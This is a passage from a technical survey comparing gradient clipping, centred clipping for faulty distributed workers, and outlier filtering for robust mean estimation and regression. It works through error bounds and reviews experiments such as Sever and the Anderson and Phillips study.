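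If most of the variance lies in a few directions, the effective rank r replaces d in the bias bound, and the error is of order σ√ε · r^(1/4). In the earlier example where the variance along the k-th axis is 1/k, r is 14.4 in a million dimensions, so clipping's error is about 2 times a filter's instead of 100 times. To get this smaller error, the analyst must choose R based on r, because a value based on d would let the outliers shift the estimate much further.

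Clipping needs only one pass over the data. Once c and R are fixed, a program can clip each point as it arrives, add it to a running sum and discard it. In 10,000 dimensions, it has to store only the centre and the sum, which are 20,000 numbers in total. A filter has to reread the data in every round to recompute the mean and the scores, and the full covariance matrix has 100 million entries. Iterative methods can find the top eigenvector without storing this matrix, but they make several more passes over the data. Because a one-pass program discards each point, it can't correct the points already in the sum if the initial centre was bad, although it can clip later points around a better one.

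## Clipping gradients during optimisation

Stochastic gradient descent fits a model by taking the data points one at a time. For each point it computes the gradient g of that point's loss at the current parameters w, then moves w a small step in the opposite direction. Clipped stochastic gradient descent first shortens any gradient longer than a chosen level Γ:

w ← w − η · min(1, Γ/‖g‖) · g,

where η is the step size. To estimate a mean, take the loss ½‖w − x‖². Its gradient is w − x, so each step moves w towards the new point x by at most ηΓ. With η = 1/t at step t and no clipping, w is always the average of the points so far. With clipping, the method resembles one-pass norm clipping of a mean, except that the centre moves after every point. In linear regression, the gradient is x(x·w − y).

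### Heavy tails without an adversary

As with norm clipping, a low level biases the result, while a high one lets rare, very long gradients throw w off. The bias is roughly proportional to 1/Γ, and the sampling error falls as 1/√n. Tsai, Prasad and colleagues (2022), in *Heavy-tailed Streaming Statistical Estimation*, therefore let Γ grow in proportion to √n, so that both errors shrink at the same rate. Earlier methods with comparable guarantees averaged a batch of order n gradients in each step, but theirs needs only one. Once the effect of the starting point has faded, their error in estimating a mean is of order

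√(tr(Σ) log(1/δ)/n)

with probability 1 − δ. For 400 dimensions, covariance I, 40,000 points and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.37.

Das, Nagaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Streaming Heavy-Tailed Statistical Estimation with Clipped SGD*, lowered the bound for the same algorithm to order

√((tr(Σ) + √(tr(Σ)‖Σ‖) · log(log n/δ))/n),

which is 0.13 in the example. The best possible order has ‖Σ‖ in place of √(tr(Σ)‖Σ‖) and no log n, which gives 0.10. Their proof starts with a crude bound on the accumulated noise, uses it to derive a tighter one, and repeats. The same analysis covers linear regression under the fourth-moment condition on the inputs, as well as logistic regression and regression with absolute errors.

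*Clipped Gradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Liu, December 2025) gives a simpler proof for convex losses that need not be smooth. The proof bounds the noise along one direction at a time, where its variance is at most ‖Σ‖ rather than tr(Σ). This removes the log n and makes the repeated refinement unnecessary.

Liu's analysis also covers gradients with infinite variance, as long as their p-th moment is finite for some p between 1 and 2. The error in the loss then falls as n^(−(1−1/p)). For p = 1.5, a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of 4.6, compared with 10 for p = 2. The bound depends on an effective dimension, which generalises the effective rank to p below 2. When this is 400 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the new bound for p = 1.5 is about 20 times smaller than the best earlier one, ignoring constants. If the variance is finite, the analysis bounds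 the average error without clipping, which then serves only to make large errors rare.

### Memory and time

Clipped gradient descent stores only w, which is 400 numbers in the example, and each step takes time of order d. An ordinary filter stores the whole dataset, which is 16 million numbers for 40,000 points.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, reduced a filter's memory to order d, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm stores the rules for down-weighting points instead of the points. A simple rule consists of a direction and a threshold, so it takes d + 1 numbers. But a filter that tests one direction per round may need order d rules, and so order d² numbers. Their filter therefore tests many directions at once, like the one with entropy-based scores, and needs few rounds.

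In a single pass, the algorithm cannot return to earlier points, so each round draws new ones and applies all the earlier rules to them. It multiplies a vector z by the covariance matrix without storing the matrix, by averaging x(x·z) over centred points x.

Under a covariance bound σ², this streaming filter achieves an error of order σ√ε in time close to nd. It needs about d²/ε samples, or 3.2 million for d = 400 and ε = 0.05, compared with 8,000 for an ordinary filter. Its guarantee also covers only the weaker adversary, who is limited to total variation distance ε. A version for linear regression with standard normal inputs has similar requirements.

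### What an adversary changes

The guarantees for heavy-tailed data do not apply to corrupted data. In the running example, the formula that Das and colleagues use for the clipping level gives about 330, ignoring constants. The outliers, which make up 5% of the data, are at 20 units, far below that level, so the algorithm returns nearly the plain average, with an error of 1.

An adversary who knows the clipping level can do more damage by placing the outliers very far away in one direction. Clipping shortens their gradients to 330, and w settles where the outliers' and inliers' gradients cancel, at 0.05 × 330/0.95 ≈ 17 units from μ. The prescribed level grows as √n, so the attack gets worse with more data. With four million points, the level rises to about 3,300 and the error to about 170. A fixed lower level avoids this growth, but the error then depends on the dimension, as it does for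 norm clipping of a mean.

In regression, lowering the clipping level may not help. In the earlier attack, clean inputs have 400 standard normal coordinates, the true coefficients are β = v, and 5% of the points are at x = 20v and y = 0. Nearly all inputs, clean or false, have length close to 20, so clipping gradients at 20 is almost the same as clipping residuals at 1. The fit therefore nearly matches Huber regression with γ = 1, whose coefficient along v is 0.024 instead of the true value of 1.

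At this fit, each outlier's gradient is only about 10 units long, while the average clean gradient is 22 units long before clipping. Clipping leaves the outliers' gradients unchanged at every step, even though all 2,000 point in the same direction. Lowering the clipping level further reduces the maximum influence of both groups in the same proportion, so it does not correct the fit. Sever and robust gradient descent can detect these outliers because they measure how much the gradients vary along v.

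Random errors partly cancel over many steps, whereas errors in a shared direction add up. The sum of T independent errors grows as √T, but the sum of εT equal ones grows as T. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, prove a bound that contains both kinds of growth. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses w and receives a gradient, which an adversary may have changed. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of some fixed choice u. If the true gradients have length at most G and the adversary changes k of them, the regret is at most of order

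‖u‖G(√T + k),

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this order in general. For T = 40,000, √T is 200, so changing up to about 200 gradients, or 0.5%, does not raise the order. Changing 5% makes k = 2,000, which is ten times √T. The average regret per round is then ‖u‖G(1/√T + ε), and its second term does not shrink with more rounds.

The algorithm clips gradients at G. This never moves a false gradient further from the true one, because the true gradient is already within the limit. Clipping alone is not enough when w may be any vector, since some learners move exponentially fast after a run of similar gradients. In a simulation, reversing 20 of 400 gradients sent such a learner far from the optimum. The algorithm therefore also penalises large values of w.

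### Setting the level from the data

In *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*, Merad and Gaïffas (2023) set the clipping level to the p-quantile of the gradients' lengths. If p = 0.9, the method shortens the longest tenth of the clean gradients at the current w to the 90th-percentile length. The level is high at the start, when gradients are long, and falls as w approaches the optimum.

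The quantile of the clean gradients' lengths is unknown, so in practice the algorithm keeps a list of the most recent gradient lengths and uses the p-quantile of that list. The list also contains outliers, so Merad and Gaïffas advise keeping p below about 1 − 2ε. They designed the method as a simpler alternative to the streaming filter, for which they knew of no implementation.

In their model, each gradient is false with probability ε, and the adversary may choose its distribution after seeing the current w. With a constant step size, w keeps fluctuating around some region instead of settling at one point. For smooth, strongly convex losses and small enough ε, its typical distance from the optimum is of order

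B_q ε^(1−1/q),

where B_q^q bounds the q-th moment of the length of the gradient noise at the optimum. This is the best possible power of ε. Moreover, q may be anywhere above 1, so the guarantee covers some distributions with infinite variance.

The weakness is B_q, which measures the noise in all directions together and is usually of order √d. When estimating a mean with covariance I and q = 2, the error is of order √(εd). For d = 400 and ε = 0.01, this is 2, compared with 0.1 for a filter. Outliers can cause an error this large, as they can when points are discarded by distance, because a covariance bound allows the 99th percentile of the clean points' distances from the mean to be 200. For Gaussian data, that percentile is about 21.6, and the outliers shift the estimate by 0.2.

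In regression, the dimension also limits how much corruption the theorem allows, because the gradient noise grows with the distance from β at a rate of about √d. With 400 standard normal inputs, the condition for q = 2 holds only up to about ε = 0.06%, or 25 corrupted points in 40,000. Merad and Gaïffas suggest that quantiles of the projections onto every direction might improve the dependence on d, but they did not pursue this because it would take too much data and computation.

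### Distributed learning with faulty workers

In distributed learning, a server sends the current parameters to n workers. Each worker computes a gradient from its own data, and the server averages the replies and takes a step. Byzantine workers, which are faulty or malicious, may reply with any vector. In every round, the server must therefore estimate a mean from n vectors, of which a fraction ε may be arbitrary.

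Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centred clipping for this purpose. The server starts from a centre v, usually the previous round's result, and computes

v ← v + (1/n) Σ clip(gᵢ − v),

where clip shortens a vector to length at most τ. It can repeat this step within a round. Suppose the expected squared distance between two honest workers' gradients is at most ρ². For ε up to 0.1 and enough repetitions, the expected squared distance from v to the honest average is then at most 4000ερ². Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce the constant, but they show that no rule can guarantee a smaller order than ερ².

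For independent gradients with covariance Σ, ρ² equals 2tr(Σ). Centred clipping therefore has error of order √(ε · tr(Σ)), while a filter with enough workers achieves √(ε‖Σ‖). The ratio of the two errors is √(tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖), which is √d when the variance is the same in every direction. With d = 400, Σ = I and ε = 0.01, the errors are 2 and 0.1, up to constants.

The gap reflects a real difference in error, not just an artefact of the proof. If the server knows only ρ, it balances the clipping bias against the outliers' influence by choosing τ of order ρ/√ε, which is about 280 here. The faulty workers can then shift the result by about 0.01 × 280 = 2.8. The lower bound of order ερ² is consistent with the filter's smaller error because it assumes only a bound on total variance, which allows all the variance to lie in one direction.

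A filter improves on centred clipping by a factor of √d only when there are many more workers than most systems have. Suppose there are 100 workers, five of them faulty, and a million parameters, with Σ = I. The honest average has a sampling error of √(10⁶/100) = 100. Centred clipping adds an error of order √(0.05 × 10⁶) ≈ 220. With so few vectors, the honest sample covariance has a top eigenvalue of about 10,000, so a filter adds an error of order √(0.05 × 10,000) ≈ 22. The filter's total error is therefore smaller by a factor of about three rather than a thousand.

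Su and Xu (2018) and Data and Diggavi (2020) used filters to combine the workers' gradients. Diakonikolas and colleagues also apply their streaming filter to distributed optimisation. Karimireddy and colleagues object that such methods take time quadratic in the dimension in every round, and they doubt that better mean estimates always lead to better training. When there are few workers, a filter can avoid the quadratic time by using the n × n matrix of inner products between the centred gradients, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to scaling. Computing this matrix takes on the order of n²d operations, which is 10¹⁰ in the example, compared with 10¹² for d². Centred clipping takes about nd operations, or 10⁸.

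### Attacks spread over many rounds

Training may not converge even if the estimate in each round is accurate. Faulty workers can send gradients of ordinary size that all deviate slightly in the same direction. Noise in the honest workers' gradients hides the deviation in any single round, but over many rounds the deviation moves the parameters away from the optimum.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any method that ignores which worker sent which gradient leaves an error that more rounds cannot remove. The result applies to medians, centred clipping and a filter that starts afresh in every round.

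Their remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

mᵢ ← (1 − b)gᵢ + b·mᵢ.

With b = 0.99 and nearly constant parameters, averaging makes the standard deviation of an honest worker's message about 14 times smaller. A steady push from a faulty worker does not average out, so it has to be about 14 times weaker to avoid standing out.

With momentum, the true gradient's average squared length over T rounds falls as √((1/n + ε)/T), so the effect of the faulty workers eventually disappears. If five of 100 workers are faulty, 1/n + ε is 0.06, compared with 0.01 with no faulty workers, and training takes about six times as many rounds. The result holds for any aggregation rule with a squared error of order ερ², including a suitable filter, but it requires the same workers to be faulty throughout. If the adversary can corrupt a different set in each round,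 no method converges to the optimum. In a one-pass data stream, each point appears only once, so it has no past gradients for momentum to average.

### Clipping as a median

Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues (2024), in *SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient*, show that clipping is a step towards a geometric median. They keep an estimate m of the gradient, update it by

m ← m + clip(g − m),

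and use m to change the parameters. The update is a standard method for minimising the average distance from m to the gradients. Replacing distance with squared distance gives momentum, which tracks the mean instead. Ordinary clipped gradient descent corresponds to resetting m to zero before every step, and centred clipping applies the same update to the workers' gradients.

Clipping therefore shares the geometric median's weakness against coordinated outliers that lie about as far from the centre as ordinary gradients do. The comparison with the geometric median fits best when the clipping level is low. When the level is high, centred clipping leaves most gradients unchanged and returns roughly their mean.

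### Clipping and filtering compared

The table compares the methods' guarantees for estimating a mean, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The numerical values are for d = 400, Σ = I and ε = 0.01, with enough data to make the sampling error negligible.

| Method | Assumption on the clean data | Error from corruption | Cost | Parameters needed | Corruption allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
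| Clipped stochastic gradient descent | Finite variance | No guarantee | Time d per point, memory d | Step size, and a level based on n, δ and the variance | None |
| Quantile clipping | Finite q-th moment for some q > 1 | √(ε · tr(Σ)) = 2 for q = 2 | Time d per point, memory d plus a list of recent lengths | Step size and quantile p | Each gradient is false with probability ε |
| Centred clipping | Bounded total variance | √(ε · tr(Σ)) = 2 | Time nd per clipping step | Level τ | Up to 10% of workers send arbitrary vectors |
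| Filter | Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε = 0.1 | Time nd per round, memory nd | σ or ε | Strong contamination |
| Streaming filter | Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε = 0.1 | Time d per point, memory d | σ and ε | A distribution within total variation distance ε |

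## What experiments show

The theory predicts that a filter's error does not grow with the dimension, while the error of methods that examine points one at a time does. Experiments on synthetic data agree with this. Results on real data are mixed, mainly because the covariance of the clean data is unknown. The tested programs also differ from the algorithms in the proofs.

### Synthetic data in up to 400 dimensions

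In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on data from N(μ, I) with ε = 0.1 and between 100 and 400 dimensions. They used n = 10d/ε² samples, or 1,000 per dimension, which kept the sampling error at about 0.03. Some outliers had one or two large coordinates, but most were no farther from μ than the clean points. Their small deviations, mostly in the same direction, moved the plain average by about 0.8 in 100 dimensions and 1.5 in 400.

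The other methods in the test were the plain average, a rule that prunes distant points, the geometric median, the halving method of Lai, Rao and Vempala, and RANSAC, which makes estimates from random subsets of the data and keeps the best one. The errors of the plain average, pruning, the geometric median and RANSAC grew with the dimension. The halving method did much better, and the filter did better still, with almost the same error as the average of the clean points.

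This confirms the main prediction for Gaussian data with a known covariance. The filter's error was smaller than its guarantee allows, which is of order ε√(log(1/ε)), or about 0.15. The guarantee must hold for the worst possible outliers, whereas these were far enough out along a shared direction for the filter to detect them.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also estimated covariance matrices, with ε = 0.05, up to 100 dimensions and n = 0.5d/ε² samples. In one version, the clean data had covariance I and every outlier was at zero. In the other, the clean data had 11 times the usual variance in one direction, and the outliers were stretched along a different one. In the higher dimensions, the filter's error was about 0.0001 higher than that of the sample covariance of the clean data, while the halving method's error was 0.1 to 2 higher.

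With 100 dimensions there were 20,000 samples, far fewer than the d²/ε² = 4 million in the theory, so even the covariance of the clean samples had an error of about 0.7. The filter could identify these outliers with much less data than an accurate covariance estimate requires.

### A genetic map of Europe

In 2008, geneticists found that projecting the genetic data of 1,387 Europeans onto the two directions of largest variance produces something close to a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of these data and added artificial outliers, which destroyed the map. Pruning did not restore it, but the filter mostly did. The halving method gave a similar but more skewed map. They could judge these results only by eye, because the true covariance is unknown.

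The filter also removed data from real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset, about 0.3%, were from Turkey. Diakonikolas and colleagues consider it reasonable for a robust algorithm to treat so few points as outliers in a mostly Western European dataset.

### When a minority looks like an outlier

Whether such removals matter depends on the purpose of the analysis. Suppose a minority makes up 2% of a population and its centre is 15 units from the majority's, while each group has a variance of 1 in every direction. Along the line between the two centres, the variance of the whole population is

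1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 15² ≈ 5.4.

If the analyst sets σ = 1, the stopping threshold is 4 and the filter starts removing the minority, whose scores are about 200 times the majority's. Removing the whole minority moves the estimated mean by only 0.3, but any model fitted to the remaining data describes only the other 98%.

The mistake here is in the choice of σ. The whole population has σ² = 5.4, which gives a threshold of about 22, at which the filter keeps everyone. The error bound is then 2.3 times as large, because false points in the same place would also survive. No algorithm can avoid this trade-off without outside information. In the genetic data, country labels showed which people the filter had removed.

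A trusted reference sample can also help. Dong and colleagues point out that scores based on large eigenvalues work poorly when the clean data vary widely in some directions. In their 2019 tests of outlier detection, they used reference samples to rescale the data so that the clean points had roughly equal variance in every direction. For example, they added words from Wikipedia articles to one section of a Sherlock Holmes book and used numerical representations of the words in another section as the reference. However, a reference sample only helps keep clean points from being mistaken for outliers if it includes the groups they belong to.

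The filter may remove even a large group of clean points. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested clean data made up of three equally large clusters. The filter's error rose sharply at high levels of corruption, possibly because it had removed an entire cluster. In 500 dimensions, neighbouring clusters were 22 units apart. The clean variance along the line through them was about 334, but the program used in the study applied a single variance estimate of about 2 to every direction.

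### False training data in regression and classification

In 2018, Diakonikolas and colleagues tested whether Sever protects a fitted model against false training data. One task was to predict the activity of drug candidates from 410 features, with 3,084 training points. The other was to recognise spam among Enron emails, with 5,116 features and 4,137 training emails. The spam data had fewer points than dimensions, far below the theory's sample size on the order of d/ε, which would be about 500,000 at 1% corruption.

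Most of the competing methods also fitted a model, removed the most suspicious points and fitted again. They scored each point by the distance of its input from the mean, its loss, the length of its gradient, or the distance of its gradient from the average gradient. The experimenters also tested RANSAC and gave it an advantage by using the test results to pick its best fit. It still did poorly, as expected in high dimensions. With 2% outliers, a random subset of 500 points is free of them only about once in 24,000 tries.

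| Test | Clean data | Sever | Competing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1% corruption, worst classification error | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| Drug data, 10% corruption, mean squared error | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |

On the drug data, most of the competing methods did worse than removing nothing. The outliers had ordinary scores under these methods, so the methods removed mainly clean points. If a method removes 5% of the data in each of four rounds but removes no outliers, the outliers' share rises from 9% to 11%. But the outliers stood well apart from the clean data along the top direction of the gradients. The theory predicts the same difference between length and direction for mean estimation.

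The strength of this evidence depends on the attacks. For regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues designed the outliers to fool the competing methods, but they also tuned the attack against Sever, whose error stayed small. For spam, they used an existing attack and reported Sever's worst result over 96 settings. An attack designed from the start around Sever's scores might do more damage.

When few outliers were added to the drug data, every method had a lower test error than a model trained on the original, uncorrupted data, apparently because the methods also removed some outliers already in the original data.

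### Why a third round helped

At 3% corruption, Sever's worst error on the spam data rose to 13.5%. Diakonikolas and colleagues looked at 48 attacks, and the error stayed below 7% on 42 of them. In the other six, the classifier labelled many of the outliers correctly, which hid them at first.

The program had stopped after two rounds, just as these outliers became visible. With three rounds, the error was at most 7.4% on all six attacks. Each round removed a smaller share of the data than in the two-round run, so the total removed was about the same. The improvement therefore came from refitting the model once more.

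The failure was due to a shortcut in the program, since the theoretical version of Sever has no fixed number of rounds.

### Fewer samples than the theory requires

A filter's stopping threshold must allow for the variance that sampling alone produces. According to Anderson and Phillips, the published code for the 2017 filter stops when the top eigenvalue is at most 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 at ε = 0.1. With 500 clean Gaussian points in 500 dimensions, however, the top eigenvalue is about

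(1 + √(d/n))² = 4.

The filter therefore keeps removing clean points until almost none are left. In 500 dimensions, the clean eigenvalue falls below 1.69 only when there are at least about 5,500 points.

Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)², which is about 6 for 500 points. They made the same change to a program that uses the entropy-based scores of Dong and colleagues. The table gives their results for corrupted Gaussian data in 500 dimensions with ε = 0.1.

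| Method | Error, 500 points | Error, 200 points | Time, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 | under 0.001 s |
| Filter, original threshold | 13.5 | 17.1 | 0.5 s |
| Filter, new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.2 s |
| Entropy-based scores, original threshold | 20.8 | 20.9 | 2.7 s |
| Entropy-based scores, new threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.7 s |
| Halving method | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.8 s |
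| Gradient descent on the weights | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 s |
| Semidefinite programming, new threshold | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 s |

An error of about 20 is close to the error of using a single clean point as the estimate, which is typically 22. With the new threshold, both programs do about as well as the average of the clean points, whose expected error is 1.05 with 450 points and 1.67 with 180.

A higher threshold also lets an adversary shift the average further. At an eigenvalue of 6, the certificate bounds the shift from outliers at √(0.1 × 6/0.9) ≈ 0.8. This is less than the sampling error, so the looser threshold does little harm with so few samples.

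The running times favor filters over semidefinite programming, which took about 20 minutes on a problem that the filter solved in a fifth of a second. They provide less evidence about the advantage of entropy-based scores. In theory, these scores save time when the outliers lie in many different directions or the dimension is very large, but the plain filter was faster in this test.

### Deleted points and heavy tails

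Anderson and Phillips also tested an adversary who only deletes data, by removing the most extreme points in one direction. No method had a smaller error than the plain average of the remaining points. This matches the theory, since a filter acts only when the variance in some direction is large. Deleting the top 10% of a Gaussian along some direction moves the mean by about 0.2 but lowers the variance in that direction from 1 to 0.71.

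The heavy-tail experiments used a multivariate t distribution with three degrees of freedom and an added cluster of outliers. The filter, the entropy-based scores, gradient descent and the halving method all had smaller errors than the average of the clean points. This agrees with the theory that one procedure can handle both heavy tails and outliers, but the gain in average error depends on the distribution. The t distribution is symmetric, so discarding its most distant points reduces the noise without adding bias. If the distribution were skewed, discarding those points could shift the estimate.

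### Real data with an unknown covariance

Language models represent each word in a sentence as a vector. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences in which "field" means a piece of land and 400 in which it means an area of study. They used four language models to compute the vectors for "field", which had 384 to 768 dimensions. The task was to estimate the mean vector for the first meaning when some of the vectors came from the second.

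The filter failed badly on all four models, and even without outliers it did worse than the plain average. The implementation again rescaled the data to match the total variance, then assumed equal variance in every direction. Real word vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so the filter treated ordinary variation as corruption. The theory predicts this failure when σ is set too low.

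Filtering with the entropy-based scores was nearly as accurate as averaging the clean vectors on all four models, but only with an extra rule that stopped the program once it had removed a fraction 2ε of the data. Without this rule the error was much larger. The rule resembles the stopping rule that has a proven guarantee for a soft filter that is given ε but not σ.

The same rule barely helped the plain filter. Other ways of choosing which points to remove improved its results on clean data but not on corrupted data. Anderson and Phillips conclude that the problem is scoring points along a single direction. If the clean data vary most in that direction, the filter can use up its removals there and miss outliers elsewhere. Entropy-based scores also account for other directions.

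The pattern was similar for 2,048-dimensional vectors of cat images mixed with dog images, and for 300-dimensional vectors of individual words. On the images, the plain filter still performed poorly with many more points than dimensions, so a shortage of data is not the only cause.

In 2019, Dong and colleagues had already compared outlier scores based on several directions with scores from the top eigenvector. In 128-dimensional synthetic data with 20% outliers, the advantage of using several directions grew with the number of outlier directions. These scores also did better on the Sherlock Holmes text and on images with artificially damaged pixels. However, Dong and colleagues rescaled the real data using a clean reference sample, which an analyst may not have.

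### Filtering compared with trimming and clipping

Anderson and Phillips tested the attack that should defeat norm clipping and similar methods, in which a tight cluster of outliers lies √d units from the mean of Gaussian data. Trimming each coordinate, taking the geometric median and discarding the points farthest from a rough centre all did considerably worse than filtering, even with many samples. At high levels of corruption, they seemed to do worse than the plain average.

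The median of means did surprisingly well in this test, at least at moderate corruption. Anderson and Phillips split the data into ten groups and took the median of the group means in each coordinate. If the outliers were spread evenly over the groups, every group mean would shift by about as much as the overall mean, and the median would not help. The method can work if most outliers fall into a few groups, which can happen when a program splits the data in the order they were generated.

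The ranking was partly reversed on the word vectors, where discarding the most distant points nearly matched the clean average on three of the four language models, while the plain filter failed. Distance helps identify outliers when they are farther away than the other points. The distance rule also removes a fixed share of the data, so a wrong value of σ cannot make it discard too much. The rule did less well on the image vectors and the individual words.

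These comparisons cover trimming and medians but not clipping. The closest test for gradients is in the Sever experiments, where removing points with long gradients worked less well than looking for a direction shared among the gradients. Clipping would shorten the long gradients but keep the points. The tests therefore support the reason for expecting a gap between clipping and filtering, but they do not measure the size of that gap.

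### How the code departs from the proofs

The proof for data with a covariance bound relies on a random threshold, but none of these experiments used one. The 2017 program instead used a tail bound tuned to remove roughly an ε-fraction of the points. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a stricter bound worked in low dimensions and a looser one in high dimensions.

Sever removed a fixed fraction of the points per round. For spam classification, this fraction also depended on the sizes of the two classes, since an attacker might put every false email into the smaller one. The entropy-based program of Anderson and Phillips likewise removed a fixed fraction, ε/2, per round.

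All of these rules need a value for ε, and the experimenters generally supplied the true one, which nobody knows in practice. Anderson and Phillips tested other values and found that the best methods were not very sensitive to the choice, as long as the value was at least the true fraction.

### Predictions that remain untested

The experiments confirm that direction matters more than distance when outliers cluster, and that a filter can then be nearly as accurate as an estimate from the clean points alone. They provide much less evidence about the worst-case error of order σ√ε under a covariance bound. Testing that would require skewed clean data with rare, distant values, and enough levels of corruption to show how the error changes with ε. The t distribution has heavy tails, but its symmetry makes it an easier case.

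The regression theory also predicts that errors grow with the condition number κ. The Sever experiments did not test this, because their synthetic inputs had κ = 1 and their tests on real data did not vary κ. For large ε, the simulations by Oliveira and colleagues agree with the predicted limit near one third, but only in five and ten dimensions.

Outliers at a moderate distance are another gap in the experiments. In the main synthetic tests, most outliers lay far out along a shared direction, so they were easy to detect once the filter had found it. A more careful adversary could place them closer. In the 2017 setting with ε = 0.1, suppose the outliers have the same spread as the clean data but are centred 2.7 units away. They raise the variance to 1 + 0.09 × 2.7² ≈ 1.66, just below the published code's threshold of 1.69, so the filter doesn't remove them. The average is then off by 0.27,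 about eight times the sampling error in that test.
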